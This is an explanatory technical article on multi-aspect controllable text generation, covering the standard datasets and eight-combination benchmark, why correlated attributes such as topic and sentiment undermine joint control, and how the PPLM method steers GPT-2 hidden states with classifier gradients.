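# Controlling several text attributes at once in language model generation, and why correlated attributes break joint control

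## The task, its terms and the usual test

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing concerned with making a language model write text with chosen properties, such as a positive tone, a particular topic or freedom from insults. By about 2020, researchers had workable methods for controlling one property at a time. Controlling several in the same text proved harder, and the literature treats it as a separate task called multi-aspect controllable text generation.

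An *aspect* is a dimension of text that someone might want to control, such as sentiment, topic or toxicity. An *attribute* is one value of an aspect, such as positive sentiment. The attributes of one aspect are mutually exclusive, so a text counts as either positive or negative. Real reviews often praise the acting and criticize the script, but the standard datasets label each text with only one sentiment. A *combination* consists of one attribute from each controlled aspect, and *joint control* means generating a single text that has every attribute in the chosen combination.

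*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the combination of sport, positive and non-toxic as its example. A cheerful report of a cup final would have all three attributes. An equally cheerful recipe has the wrong topic, and a gleeful match report that insults the losing side is toxic. Both fail at joint control because they have only two of the three attributes.

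### How a model writes, and where to push it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, write with the chain rule:

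$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The finished text gets its sentiment and its topic from many small choices of this kind.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers set during training. One way to get positive text is to change those weights by training the model further on positive examples. Another is to train a new model with attribute labels in its input. CTRL, for example, has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained with more than 50 labels. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) objected in *Plug and Play Language Models* that further training requires a separate run for each attribute, and that training a new model is expensive and fixes the list of attributes in advance.

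They instead leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, as does most later work on joint control. One can alter the probabilities of the next token directly, alter the internal activations from which the model computes them, or feed in extra vectors ahead of the text. The component that intervenes is called a *controller*. Controllers can be very small. The sentiment controller of Dathathri and colleagues had roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, while the model it steered had 345 million. Controllers can also be reused, so someone who has one for positive sentiment and another for sport would naturally want to switch on both to get positive sports writing.

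Controllers come in many designs, but they draw on a few common tools.

A *classifier* is a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each label in a set, for instance 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative. It learns from labelled examples and can then score new texts or help steer a language model towards a chosen label.

A *soft prompt*, or *prefix*, is a short sequence of vectors used in place of a prompt's words, either placed before the input or fed to the model's attention layers. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model generates text with the desired attribute, but doesn't change the model's weights.

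A *latent space* is a space of vectors produced by an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar attributes lie near each other in this space, so finding a text that is both positive and about sport means searching where the vectors of positive texts overlap with those of texts about sport.

### Bayes' rule for control

An unsteered model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. Control calls for $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of $x$ given that the text has attribute $a$. Dathathri and colleagues get from one to the other with Bayes' rule:

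$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\, p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator $p(a)$ is the overall probability of the attribute. It is the same for every $x$, so it does not affect how the texts rank, and the formula can omit it by using $\propto$ ("is proportional to") instead of an equals sign. Of the two remaining factors, the language model provides $p(x)$, which is high for plausible text, and a classifier provides $p(a \mid x)$, which is high for text that shows the attribute.

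Both $p(x)$ and $p(a \mid x)$ are needed. The string "wonderful wonderful wonderful" would get a high $p(a \mid x)$ for positive sentiment but a very low $p(x)$. Dathathri and colleagues warn that optimizing the classifier's score alone soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, so their system also pulls the output back towards what the unsteered model would have produced.

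The rule also works one token at a time, which is how Krause and colleagues apply it. Suppose that after the words "The match was", the model gives "dull" a probability of 0.06 and "thrilling" 0.02. A sentiment classifier puts the chance that the text is positive at 0.1 with "dull" and 0.9 with "thrilling". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.006 for "dull" and 0.018 for "thrilling", so "thrilling" goes from a third as likely as "dull" to three times as likely. The products for all tokens are then rescaled to add up to one, and sampling continues as usual.

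For a combination, the single attribute becomes a list:

$$p(x \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto p(x)\, p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x)$$

The last factor is now the probability that the text has all the attributes together. Few people have a classifier for this joint probability. They have separate classifiers for sentiment, topic and toxicity, and the obvious shortcut is to multiply the scores, $p(a_1 \mid x)\, p(a_2 \mid x) \cdots p(a_n \mid x)$. This is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text. Each classifier must also be accurate on texts with every combination of attributes, including combinations that were rare in its training data.

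Soft prompts and latent vectors are meant to approximate the same $p(x \mid a_1, \dots, a_n)$ without computing the product. Bayes' rule is still a useful description of that distribution.

### Training data with one label each

The ideal training set for joint control would contain many texts for every combination of attributes, each labelled for every aspect. Such sets are hard to find, largely because the number of combinations multiplies with each added aspect. Two sentiments, four topics and the choice between toxic and non-toxic make 16 combinations, and one more aspect with five attributes would make 80. Labelling each aspect in a separate dataset takes far less work, because the numbers of attributes are added rather than multiplied, giving eight to cover in the first case and thirteen in the second. Liu and colleagues say that researchers reuse datasets labelled for only one aspect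 because data for arbitrary combinations is hard to find.

Three of these have become standard. The one for sentiment is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDb after the website the reviews come from. It has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. It includes only strongly positive or strongly negative reviews.

Topic labels come from AG News. The commonly used version comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), which started with 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources. It keeps only the title and description of each article, and only the four largest categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), the collection had 81,456 articles on world news but only 41,194 on science and technology. The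 training set balances the categories by using 30,000 randomly chosen articles from each.

The toxicity data are comments from English Wikipedia discussion pages, which the Google unit Jigsaw released for a public competition. According to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred*, the training portion has 159,571 comments, each labeled yes or no for toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A "yes" means that most annotators chose that label, according to TensorFlow's documentation for *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*. The comments have no labels for sentiment or topic.

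A text with one label can have other attributes too. An article about rising inflation has the label business, and most readers would also call it negative. Liu and colleagues call the labelled attribute explicit and the unlabelled one implicit. Drawing 30,000 articles per topic balances the labelled attribute but doesn't control how many of the business articles are negative.

The split also ties each aspect to one kind of writing. All the sentiment labels are on film reviews, so a controller can easily learn the style of a film review along with the sentiment. Krause and colleagues found that a model they had trained on IMDb tended to turn any prompt into a film review.

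### The eight-combination test

The usual test of joint control on these datasets comes from *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022). Liu and colleagues reused its design, including the prompts, two years later. Gu and colleagues train on 10,000 sentences from each dataset, divided equally among its attributes, with 5,000 for each sentiment and 2,500 for each topic. Nearly all the systems they compare use GPT-2 medium as the language model, which has 345 million parameters and is very small by present standards.

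Two sentiments, four topics and one setting for toxicity (always non-toxic) make eight combinations. For each of them the system has to continue 35 short prompts, which come from the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues. Twenty read like openings from an essay, such as "In summary" or "The issue focused on". The other fifteen are things like "The potato", "The lake" and "The president of the country". Most have no particular connection to the target, so a system may have to produce negative business news that begins with "The chicken". With five continuations for each prompt and combination, the total is

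$$8 \times 35 \times 5 = 1{,}400$$

texts, or 175 per combination. None of the prompts is there to provoke toxic language. As Gu and colleagues point out, that makes non-toxicity easier to achieve.

Automatic classifiers then score the texts for *attribute relevance*, separately for each aspect. Gu and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier on Yelp reviews and the topic classifier on AG News articles that they had withheld from the systems being tested. For non-toxicity, they used Google's Perspective API, an online service that rates comments. The main score is the unweighted average of the three relevance scores.

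They report the standard deviation across combinations alongside the average. It distinguishes systems that have the same average, such as one that scores 80 on all eight combinations and one that scores 100 on four and 60 on the other four.

The headline figure also differs from the *joint success rate*, the share of texts that have all the target attributes. If 80% of the texts have the right sentiment and 80% have the right topic, the share with both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. For this reason, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) reports the joint figure beside the average.

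A text can hit every attribute and still be unreadable, so the test includes two measures of quality. *Perplexity* stands in for fluency. A second language model, here GPT-2 large, reads the text and computes how probable each token was given the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 30 means that the scoring model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

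*Distinctness* measures variety. It is the number of different word sequences of a given length divided by the total number of sequences of that length, and the test averages the result for lengths one, two and three. For example, "the game the game" has two distinct words out of four (0.5), two distinct word pairs out of three (0.67) and two distinct three-word sequences out of two (1.0), so its average is 0.72. Gu and colleagues compute this over texts from different prompts, so a system that writes much the same sentence after every prompt scores low.

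Measuring both perplexity and distinctness helps because a phrase repeated endlessly can have very low perplexity, and a random jumble of words can have high distinctness.

Finally, for a sample of the systems, three human raters grade each text from 1 to 5 on fluency and on each of the three attributes, without knowing which system wrote it.

### Asking instead of steering

Anyone can now tell a chat model to write a positive, non-toxic piece of business news, but the instruction does not by itself make a rare combination of attributes common in what the model has learned, or keep other attributes from changing. Like other control methods, it works by shifting the probabilities of the next token. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) applies the same task definition to instruction-following models, with "joy" and "sport" as its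 example. In the rewriting experiments of *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), large models also changed attributes that the user had not asked them to change, and neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem. Researchers also still steer large models by intervening on their internal workings, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a suite of tests for the unintended changes this causes.

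## Four ways correlated attributes defeat joint control

On the eight-combination test, Gu and colleagues report a mean sentiment score of 64.7 for Dathathri and colleagues' system. The standard deviation across combinations is 24.8, so the best and worst combinations must be at least 45 points apart.

Correlation between attributes in the training data doesn't by itself break joint control. If most business news in the data is gloomy, a system won't necessarily struggle to write cheerful business news. The first example below is a case where correlation causes no trouble. The small corpora and the probabilities in the examples are hypothetical.

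### When correlation does no harm

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, half are world news and half are sport. Only 50 of the world news articles are positive, compared with 400 of the sport articles. Someone wants positive world news and has a perfect classifier for topic and another for sentiment.

Each classifier reads a finished article and returns either 1 or 0. The product of the two is 1 for the 50 positive world articles and 0 for the other 950. Multiplying the classifiers therefore picks out exactly the right texts, however strongly topic and sentiment are correlated in the corpus:

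$$p(a, b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\, p(b \mid x)$$

This property is *conditional independence*. Someone who has read the article learns nothing new about its sentiment from being told its topic, because the text already determines both. Across the whole corpus, the attributes are far from independent. Half of the articles are world news and 45% are positive, so 22.5% would be positive world news if the two were unrelated, but only 5% are. The formula still holds because it doesn't multiply those overall shares. It holds even when the text determines only one of the two attributes, because an attribute that is certain given the text is independent of the other.

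Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) use the same reasoning for images in *CoInD*. If the finished image determines each attribute, the attributes are independent given the image, even when hidden common causes make them correlated in the training set.

Real systems fall short of this ideal in four ways.

### Unfinished text

A language model chooses its next token before the rest of the text exists, so a controller that acts on tokens has to judge an unfinished text. The probability that such a text will end up with attribute $a$ is an average over all the ways it could continue. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, call this the expected attribute probability:

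$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(a \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t})\, p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far and $x_{>t}$ is a possible continuation. The text so far usually doesn't determine either attribute, even if every finished text determines both.

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two candidates for the next token, A and B. The target is again positive world news. The table gives the probability of each kind of finished text after each token.

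| Finished text | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| World, positive | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| World, negative | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Sport, positive | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Sport, negative | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **World (either sentiment)** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Positive (either topic)** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Product of those two** | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The product is higher for B (0.25) than for A (0.18), but the actual chance of positive world news is much higher for A (0.12) than for B (0.02). Token B almost always leads to either grim world news or cheerful sport. Half of its continuations are world news and half are positive, but very few are both, and the two separate probabilities of 0.5 don't show how rarely the attributes occur together.

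A system that weights the tokens by these products chooses B 58% of the time. If nothing steers the text after that, 6.2% of the results are positive world news, slightly below the 7% without any steering, even though both controllers are perfectly accurate. Weighting the tokens by the true joint probability would have given 10.6%. A real system would keep steering after this token and might recover some of the loss, but B has very few continuations that are positive world news.

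The product is 1.5 times the true figure after token A and 12.5 times after token B. When the system rescales the probabilities afterwards, the error would cancel if this factor were the same for every token, but because the factors differ, some of the error remains.

One remedy is to multiply first and average afterwards. Weng and colleagues approximate the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text in which it is feasible to sum over every continuation exactly. For two attributes, they multiply the classifiers for complete texts and then take the average, which is the right order. (Their introduction describes the method as multiplying the expected probabilities of the separate attributes, which is the order that fails in the example above. The equations in their experiment on combinations are the ones to follow.)

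A test of joint control on GPT-2 large used 7,500 prompts and required texts to be both political and non-toxic. Joint control matched the results of controlling each attribute separately. But the two attributes had no significant negative correlation in the data, so the test was fairly easy.

The other remedy is the chain rule, which needs no independence at all:

$$p(a, b \mid x_{\le t}) = p(a \mid x_{\le t})\, p(b \mid x_{\le t}, a)$$

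After A, 90% of continuations are world news, and 13.3% of those are positive, which gives the correct 0.12. After B, the figures are 50% and 4%, which give 0.02. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) uses this approach for documents in which each sentence has its own control code, and its most complete version assumes no conditional independence between the codes. The second factor is difficult to estimate because it needs a classifier for sentiment *among texts with a given topic*. Training one requires texts labeled for both topic and sentiment, which the standard datasets lack.

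### Leakage

Many controllers are built by comparing averages. To make a *steering vector* for business news, for example, one runs business articles and other articles through a model, records the hidden states (the model's internal activations), and subtracts the average hidden state for the other articles from the average for the business articles. Adding this vector to the hidden states during generation should move the text towards business news.

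What the vector contains depends on how else the two groups of articles differ. Suppose that each hidden state is a simple sum:

$$h = \alpha\, a\, u + \beta\, b\, w + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for business articles and 0 for others, and $b$ is 1 for negative articles and 0 for positive ones. The vector $u$ is the direction for business, $w$ is the direction for negativity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. If the noise averages out to zero in both groups, the difference of the averages is

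$$\bar{h}_{a} - \bar{h}_{\text{not } a} = \alpha\, u + \beta\,\bigl[P(b \mid a) - P(b \mid \text{not } a)\bigr]\, w$$

The first term is the controller's intended effect, and the second is leakage. If 80% of the business articles and 20% of the other articles are negative, the business vector includes $0.6\beta$ of negativity. If 70% are negative in both groups, nothing leaks, even though negative articles far outnumber positive ones.

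Leakage is especially bad for rare combinations, because it affects both controllers. Let the two groups be the same size and set both strengths to 1. The business vector is then $u + 0.6w$. By the same calculation, the vector for positive sentiment is $-w - 0.6u$, so it pushes away from business. Adding the two gives

$$(u + 0.6w) + (-w - 0.6u) = 0.4u - 0.4w$$

and 60% of each intended effect has disappeared. Someone who asks for *negative* business news gets $1.6u + 1.6w$, a push four times as strong from controllers trained on the same data.

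In this simple case, multiplying the weak push by 2.5 would give the intended result, but it would also multiply any errors in the vectors. Extra strength doesn't help someone who wants business news and has no preference about sentiment, because at any strength they get 0.6 units of negative sentiment for each unit of business.

Research on steering vectors supports the formula reasonably well. In the idealized example of *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), where the two sets of texts differ only in the target behavior, the difference of means recovers the right direction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), when the bad examples in the data consistently showed some other behavior, the vector tilted towards that behavior. Random corruption and wrong labels didn't tilt it systematically. The formula predicts this, since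 randomly swapping labels in both groups shortens the vector without turning it.

The same work tried a robust estimator of the mean, which held up well until 40% of the data were corrupt. It could easily backfire with correlated attributes, because robust estimators limit the influence of unusual examples. Among mostly negative business articles, the unusual examples are the positive ones, and only these keep the leakage down.

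Leakage can also be nearly total. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". On contradiction items, success almost always meant answering "contradiction", and failure meant answering "entailment". A vector built from successes and failures therefore captures a preference for one answer, even if it was meant to capture reasoning. Principal component analysis, which uses the direction of greatest variation instead of a difference of means, had the same problem, and accuracy on entailment items dropped to 44.2%. Proposed remedies include balanced data.

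Balancing the data isn't always possible, because some attributes naturally go together. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a model that writes formal responses with one that writes in a child's tone. A child's tone is also informal, so a simple weighted combination weakens the formality. It would be hard to find enough formal text in a child's tone to break that link.

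Language models also show evidence of leakage between attributes before anyone builds a controller. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are small predictors fitted to a model's activations, to read facts about people and places from the hidden states of four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe for the year a person started work predicted the person's birth year better than the probe trained on birth years did. The models had learned real correlations between such facts and tended to exaggerate them. Dates are very different from sentiment and topic, but the result makes it less likely that balancing the controllers' training data would be enough to separate correlated attributes.

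The formula also assumes that $u$ and $w$ are separate directions. If they overlap, even a perfectly clean business vector moves the hidden state along $w$. This effect, called interference, can occur even when the labels are uncorrelated. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using steering vectors for four values that people bring to questions about climate change, such as social justice and factual accuracy.

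For their main set of vectors, they ran the same 1,255 questions with a persona prompt for the value and with a neutral prompt, so the questions were balanced. Vectors extracted from contrasts of this kind still had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. This may be partly because every persona was compared with a neutral prompt, so anything the personas had in common, such as taking a side, would end up in all four vectors.

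Pan and colleagues correct for the overlap by solving for the mixture of vectors that produces exactly the requested amount along each direction. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this increased the gap between the effect on the target value and the effect on the others from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. But the leakage in the text was much milder than the overlap between vectors suggests. Without the correction, judges found more emphasis on the non-target values in the steered answer 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The effect on the target was also small, at 55.2%. Overlap between vectors can therefore warn of leakage, but it is a poor measure of how much the finished text will change.

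### Too few examples

If a tenth of the 2,500 business articles that Gu and colleagues use are positive, a controller has 250 positive examples to learn from and 2,250 negative ones. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so any average over the positive articles is about three times as uncertain as one over the negative articles.

Errors on the smaller group also add little to the training loss. A sentiment classifier that labeled all business news negative would classify 90% of these articles correctly but get every positive one wrong. Giving the 250 positive articles more weight would correct this imbalance, but it wouldn't add any variety to the examples of positive business writing. A latent-space method has to estimate the region where the two attributes overlap from the same few texts, and that region may be far from the midpoint between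 the average positive text and the average business text.

Some systems estimate an attribute's probability by sampling continuations, which has a similar problem. After token B in the earlier example, only 2% of continuations were positive world news. A system that sampled 20 continuations would find no positive world news about two times in three, so it could not distinguish a rare outcome from an impossible one. Weng and colleagues make the same point about rare attributes in general, noting that trained classifiers have too little data and estimates from samples vary too much.

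Text experiments make it hard to tell how much damage comes from scarcity and how much from multiplying probabilities that aren't independent. Gaudi and colleagues separate the two using images of handwritten digits in ten colors. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, on three versions of the data. One had every combination of digit and color equally often, one had every combination but unequally often, and one had only some combinations. They then asked for a particular digit in a particular color, either by giving the model both attributes at once (joint sampling) or by combining its separate predictions for digit and for color. The table gives the percentage of images with both attributes right. Its last column is for CoInD, which also combines separate predictions but adds a penalty during training whenever they disagree with the joint one.

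| Combinations in training | Joint sampling | Separate predictions combined | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98 | 98.15 | 99.99 |
| All, unequally often | 99.98 | 86.10 | 99.95 |
| Some missing | 33.14 | 7.40 | 52.38 |

The middle row shows the independence problem on its own. The model could produce every combination when sampled jointly, so it had seen enough examples of each. The loss of almost 14 points came entirely from combining separate predictions, and training for independence removed it. In the bottom row, joint sampling also failed, and the same training got only about halfway, because no rule for combining predictions can fully replace examples the model has never had.

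Gaudi and colleagues attribute the results in the middle row to dependencies the model learned from unbalanced data. The unfinished-text problem probably contributes too, since a partly denoised image determines neither the digit nor the color. Because digits are far simpler than news articles, these numbers are better evidence that the two problems are distinct than of how large either one is in text.

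The number of examples a controller needs depends on what it has to learn. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for 76 fictional and historical characters on about 300 question-and-answer pairs each, and their system imitated the large majority of the characters better than a prompt did. Each classifier is a list of weights, one per token. Three hundred examples may be enough to recognize a Norse god by his vocabulary, but they would do less for a controller that had to learn how good news about a company differs from good news about a football team.

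### What the base model prefers to write

Even a controller that has learned everything correctly starts from the habits of the language model that it steers. If the model writes negative business news nine times as often as positive, the controller has to overcome odds of nine to one just to reach an even split. In logarithms, the push it needs is

$$\ln 9 \approx 2.2 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Getting 90% positive articles takes a push of $\ln 81$, or about 4.4 nats.

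If the model already writes twice as much positive sports news as negative, the same 2.2 nats raises the odds of a positive sports article to 18 to 1, so 95% of the articles are positive. The same controller at the same setting therefore succeeds 95% of the time with sport and 50% of the time with business, even with no leakage and no shortage of training data. Differences like this would by themselves produce a large spread in success rates across combinations.

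In principle, Bayes' rule solves this problem. A perfect classifier gives every negative article a probability of zero, which amounts to unlimited control strength. The only drawback is inefficiency, since someone who generated articles and discarded the negative ones would need ten drafts on average to get a positive one. Practical controllers have to limit their strength because stronger control makes the text less fluent. When Weng and colleagues raised the control strength from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell but perplexity rose.

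Balancing the controller's training data does not help with this problem, because the preference is in the base model. A user could set a different control strength for each combination of attributes, but would first have to measure the strength of the model's preference for or against each one.

### Skew is not dependence

Researchers often call a dataset imbalanced without specifying which of two things they mean. *Skew* means that one attribute is more common than its alternative. *Dependence* means that the share of one attribute changes with another. Either can occur without the other, as in these two corpora of 1,000 articles:

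| | Business: negative / positive | Sport: negative / positive | Negative overall | Leakage into the business vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew only | 350 / 150 | 350 / 150 | 70% | 0 |
| Dependence only | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 50% | $0.6\beta$ |

Someone who checked only the totals would reject the first corpus and accept the second, although only the second corrupts a steering vector. Skew still matters because it can make a combination scarce, and because a base model trained on skewed text will produce the more common attribute more often.

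The two can be far apart in a real dataset. *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) controls sentiment and type of food in Yelp restaurant reviews, and reports the number of reviews for each combination. The last column gives shares calculated from those counts.

| Food | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 25,169 | 89,411 | 22.0% |
| American | 72,641 | 299,293 | 19.5% |
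| Asian | 47,680 | 185,551 | 20.4% |

There are about four negative reviews for every positive one, but the share of positive reviews barely changes from one food to another. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect link, is about 0.02, compared with 0.6 in the dependence-only corpus above. With 719,745 reviews, even an association this small passes any test of statistical significance, so its size is more informative. By the leakage formula, a vector for Mexican food would pick up only about $0.02\beta$ of positive sentiment.

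The sentiment columns may well be swapped. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) reports that the dataset these reviews come from has 2,056,132 positive and 639,272 negative reviews, so 76% are positive. Selecting three types of food is unlikely to turn that into 80% negative. Swapping the columns back gives positive shares of 78.0%, 80.5% and 79.6% and leaves Cramér's V unchanged.

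Yang and colleagues drew 30,000 training reviews for each attribute, which removed the skew, and the attributes were hardly dependent to begin with. Some combinations were still much harder than others. When they joined two prompts without further training, positive reviews of Mexican food scored 87.5 on average across the two attributes, and negative reviews of American food scored 69.9. According to the printed counts, these are the rarest and the most common of the six combinations, so scarcity would predict the opposite result. If the columns are swapped, their counts are fairly similar (89,411 and 72,641). Frequency explains little in either case. American food may be harder to recognize in a review than Mexican food.

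Subramanian and colleagues offer a useful comparison because every review in their Yelp data is labeled for sentiment, restaurant type and the author's gender. Their system, which rewrites existing reviews, reached 87.4% accuracy on sentiment when trained to control sentiment alone and 88.5% when trained to control all three attributes. Adding attributes to the training did not weaken control over sentiment, but the test changed only one attribute at a time, which is easier than imposing a whole new combination.

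## PPLM: pushing hidden states with classifier gradients

Dathathri and colleagues built Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) in 2019 to steer GPT-2 medium without retraining it. Before each new token, PPLM adjusts the model's stored hidden states for the text so far to make the chosen attribute more probable. Most later work on joint control uses PPLM as a baseline.

### One token, step by step

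GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose attention layers use information from earlier tokens. For every token, each layer stores a *key* vector, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a *value* vector, which holds the information passed to them. In GPT-2 medium, these vectors contain 49,152 numbers per token across all layers. PPLM edits only these numbers, because later predictions depend on the earlier text only through them.

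1. The language model reads the latest token and computes probabilities for the next one.
2. An attribute model uses the result to estimate $\log p(a \mid x)$, the log-probability that the text has attribute $a$.
3. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the gradient. It gives the direction in which to change the stored numbers to raise $\log p(a \mid x)$ fastest.
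4. PPLM moves the stored numbers a short way in that direction, then repeats the first three steps with the new numbers. It does this three to ten times.
5. The language model recomputes the probabilities from the edited keys and values, and a sampling procedure picks the token.

The attribute model can be as simple as a list of words, known as a *bag of words*. For science, the list includes "atom", "laboratory" and "experiment". The score is the log of the total probability that the language model gives to the $k$ listed words as the next token:

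$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

For sentiment, PPLM uses a one-layer classifier that takes as input the average of the model's hidden states over the text, including the next token, which the model hasn't chosen yet. Picking a single token would block the gradient, so PPLM feeds in a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because PPLM looks only one token ahead, the unfinished-text problem fully applies.

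Let $H_t$ stand for the stored keys and values and $\Delta H_t$ for the edit, which starts at zero. The gradient from step 3 is then $g = \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$, and each update is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. The denominator rescales the gradient separately for each layer. When $\gamma = 1$, every step has length $\alpha$, whatever the gradient's length.

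PPLM keeps the text fluent with two safeguards. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's next-token probabilities $\tilde p_{t+1}$ have moved from the original $p_{t+1}$. The other mixes the two distributions just before sampling:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\, p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

Here $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If steering has raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.2, a $\gamma_{gm}$ of 0.9 cuts it to about 0.09 before this rescaling, while a token at 0.2 in both distributions stays at 0.2.

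Finally, PPLM can write several texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep those that the attribute model scores highest. The main settings were:

| Setting | Topic (word list) | Sentiment (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Exponent $\gamma$ | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing exponent $\gamma_{gm}$ | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) | 0.95 |
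| Texts per batch | 10 | 10 |

### Adding attributes means adding gradients

To control several attributes, PPLM multiplies their probabilities. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, who adapted PPLM to edit existing text, give the example of a review about kitchens and electronics but nothing electrical. Its score is $p(\text{kitchen})\, p(\text{electronics})\, [1 - p(\text{electrical})]$. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the gradients simply add up, each with a weight $w_i$ that the user can change:

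$$g = \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a_i \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$$

This takes the same shortcut of multiplying separate classifiers, which fails when attributes depend on each other given the unfinished text. Adding gradients also causes a problem when they point in different directions.

Suppose the model stores only two numbers, and the target is positive business news. The gradient for positive sentiment is $(0, 2)$. The business classifier was trained on mostly gloomy articles, so its gradient is $(4, -3)$, which pushes towards business and, through leakage, away from positive sentiment. With $\gamma = 1$, a small step changes an attribute's log-probability by roughly $\alpha$ times the dot product of that attribute's gradient and the step's direction.

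| Gradients followed | Sum | Change in log p(business) | Change in log p(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business only | $(4, -3)$ | $+5.0\alpha$ | $-1.2\alpha$ |
| Positive only | $(0, 2)$ | $-3.0\alpha$ | $+2.0\alpha$ |
| Both, equal weights | $(4, -1)$ | $+4.6\alpha$ | $-0.5\alpha$ |
| Both, positive weighted 3 | $(4, 3)$ | $+1.4\alpha$ | $+1.2\alpha$ |

With equal weights, the business gradient dominates and the text becomes slightly less positive, even though a controller for positive sentiment is running. Any weight between 1.5 and about 4.2 on the positive gradient would improve both attributes.

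If the topic is world news instead, with a gradient of $(0.8, -0.6)$, the topic gradient has the same direction as before but is only a fifth as long. A weight of 3 on the positive gradient now makes the text less about world news. Only weights from 0.3 to about 0.83 help both attributes, so no single weight works for both topics.

Rescaling each gradient to the same length before adding them would fix both cases. The sum of two equal-length gradients improves both attributes unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With three attributes, however, if two gradients point the same way and the third is more than 120 degrees from them, the sum makes the third attribute worse.

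Even when attributes don't conflict, they share a step of fixed length. If two attributes have equally long gradients at right angles, the step has only 71% of the effect on each that it would have on one alone. With three, this falls to 58%.

Some conflicts ease as generation goes on. For a binary classifier, the gradient of $\log p$ is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.98 than at 0.5. Once the text is clearly about business, the topic gradient is small and the sentiment gradient can dominate the update.

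The push from a word list, by contrast, stays at nearly full strength. The list's score would reach its maximum only if the next token were certain to be a listed word, which almost never happens in normal writing. A word list can also favor a sentiment, even without any training data. PPLM's legal list includes "murder", "manslaughter" and "fraud", which makes cheerful legal text harder to generate.

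### What the original experiments showed

Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 texts on seven topics and 90 texts for sentiment with each version of the system. Human annotators compared the texts in pairs and marked whether one, both or neither had the attribute. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

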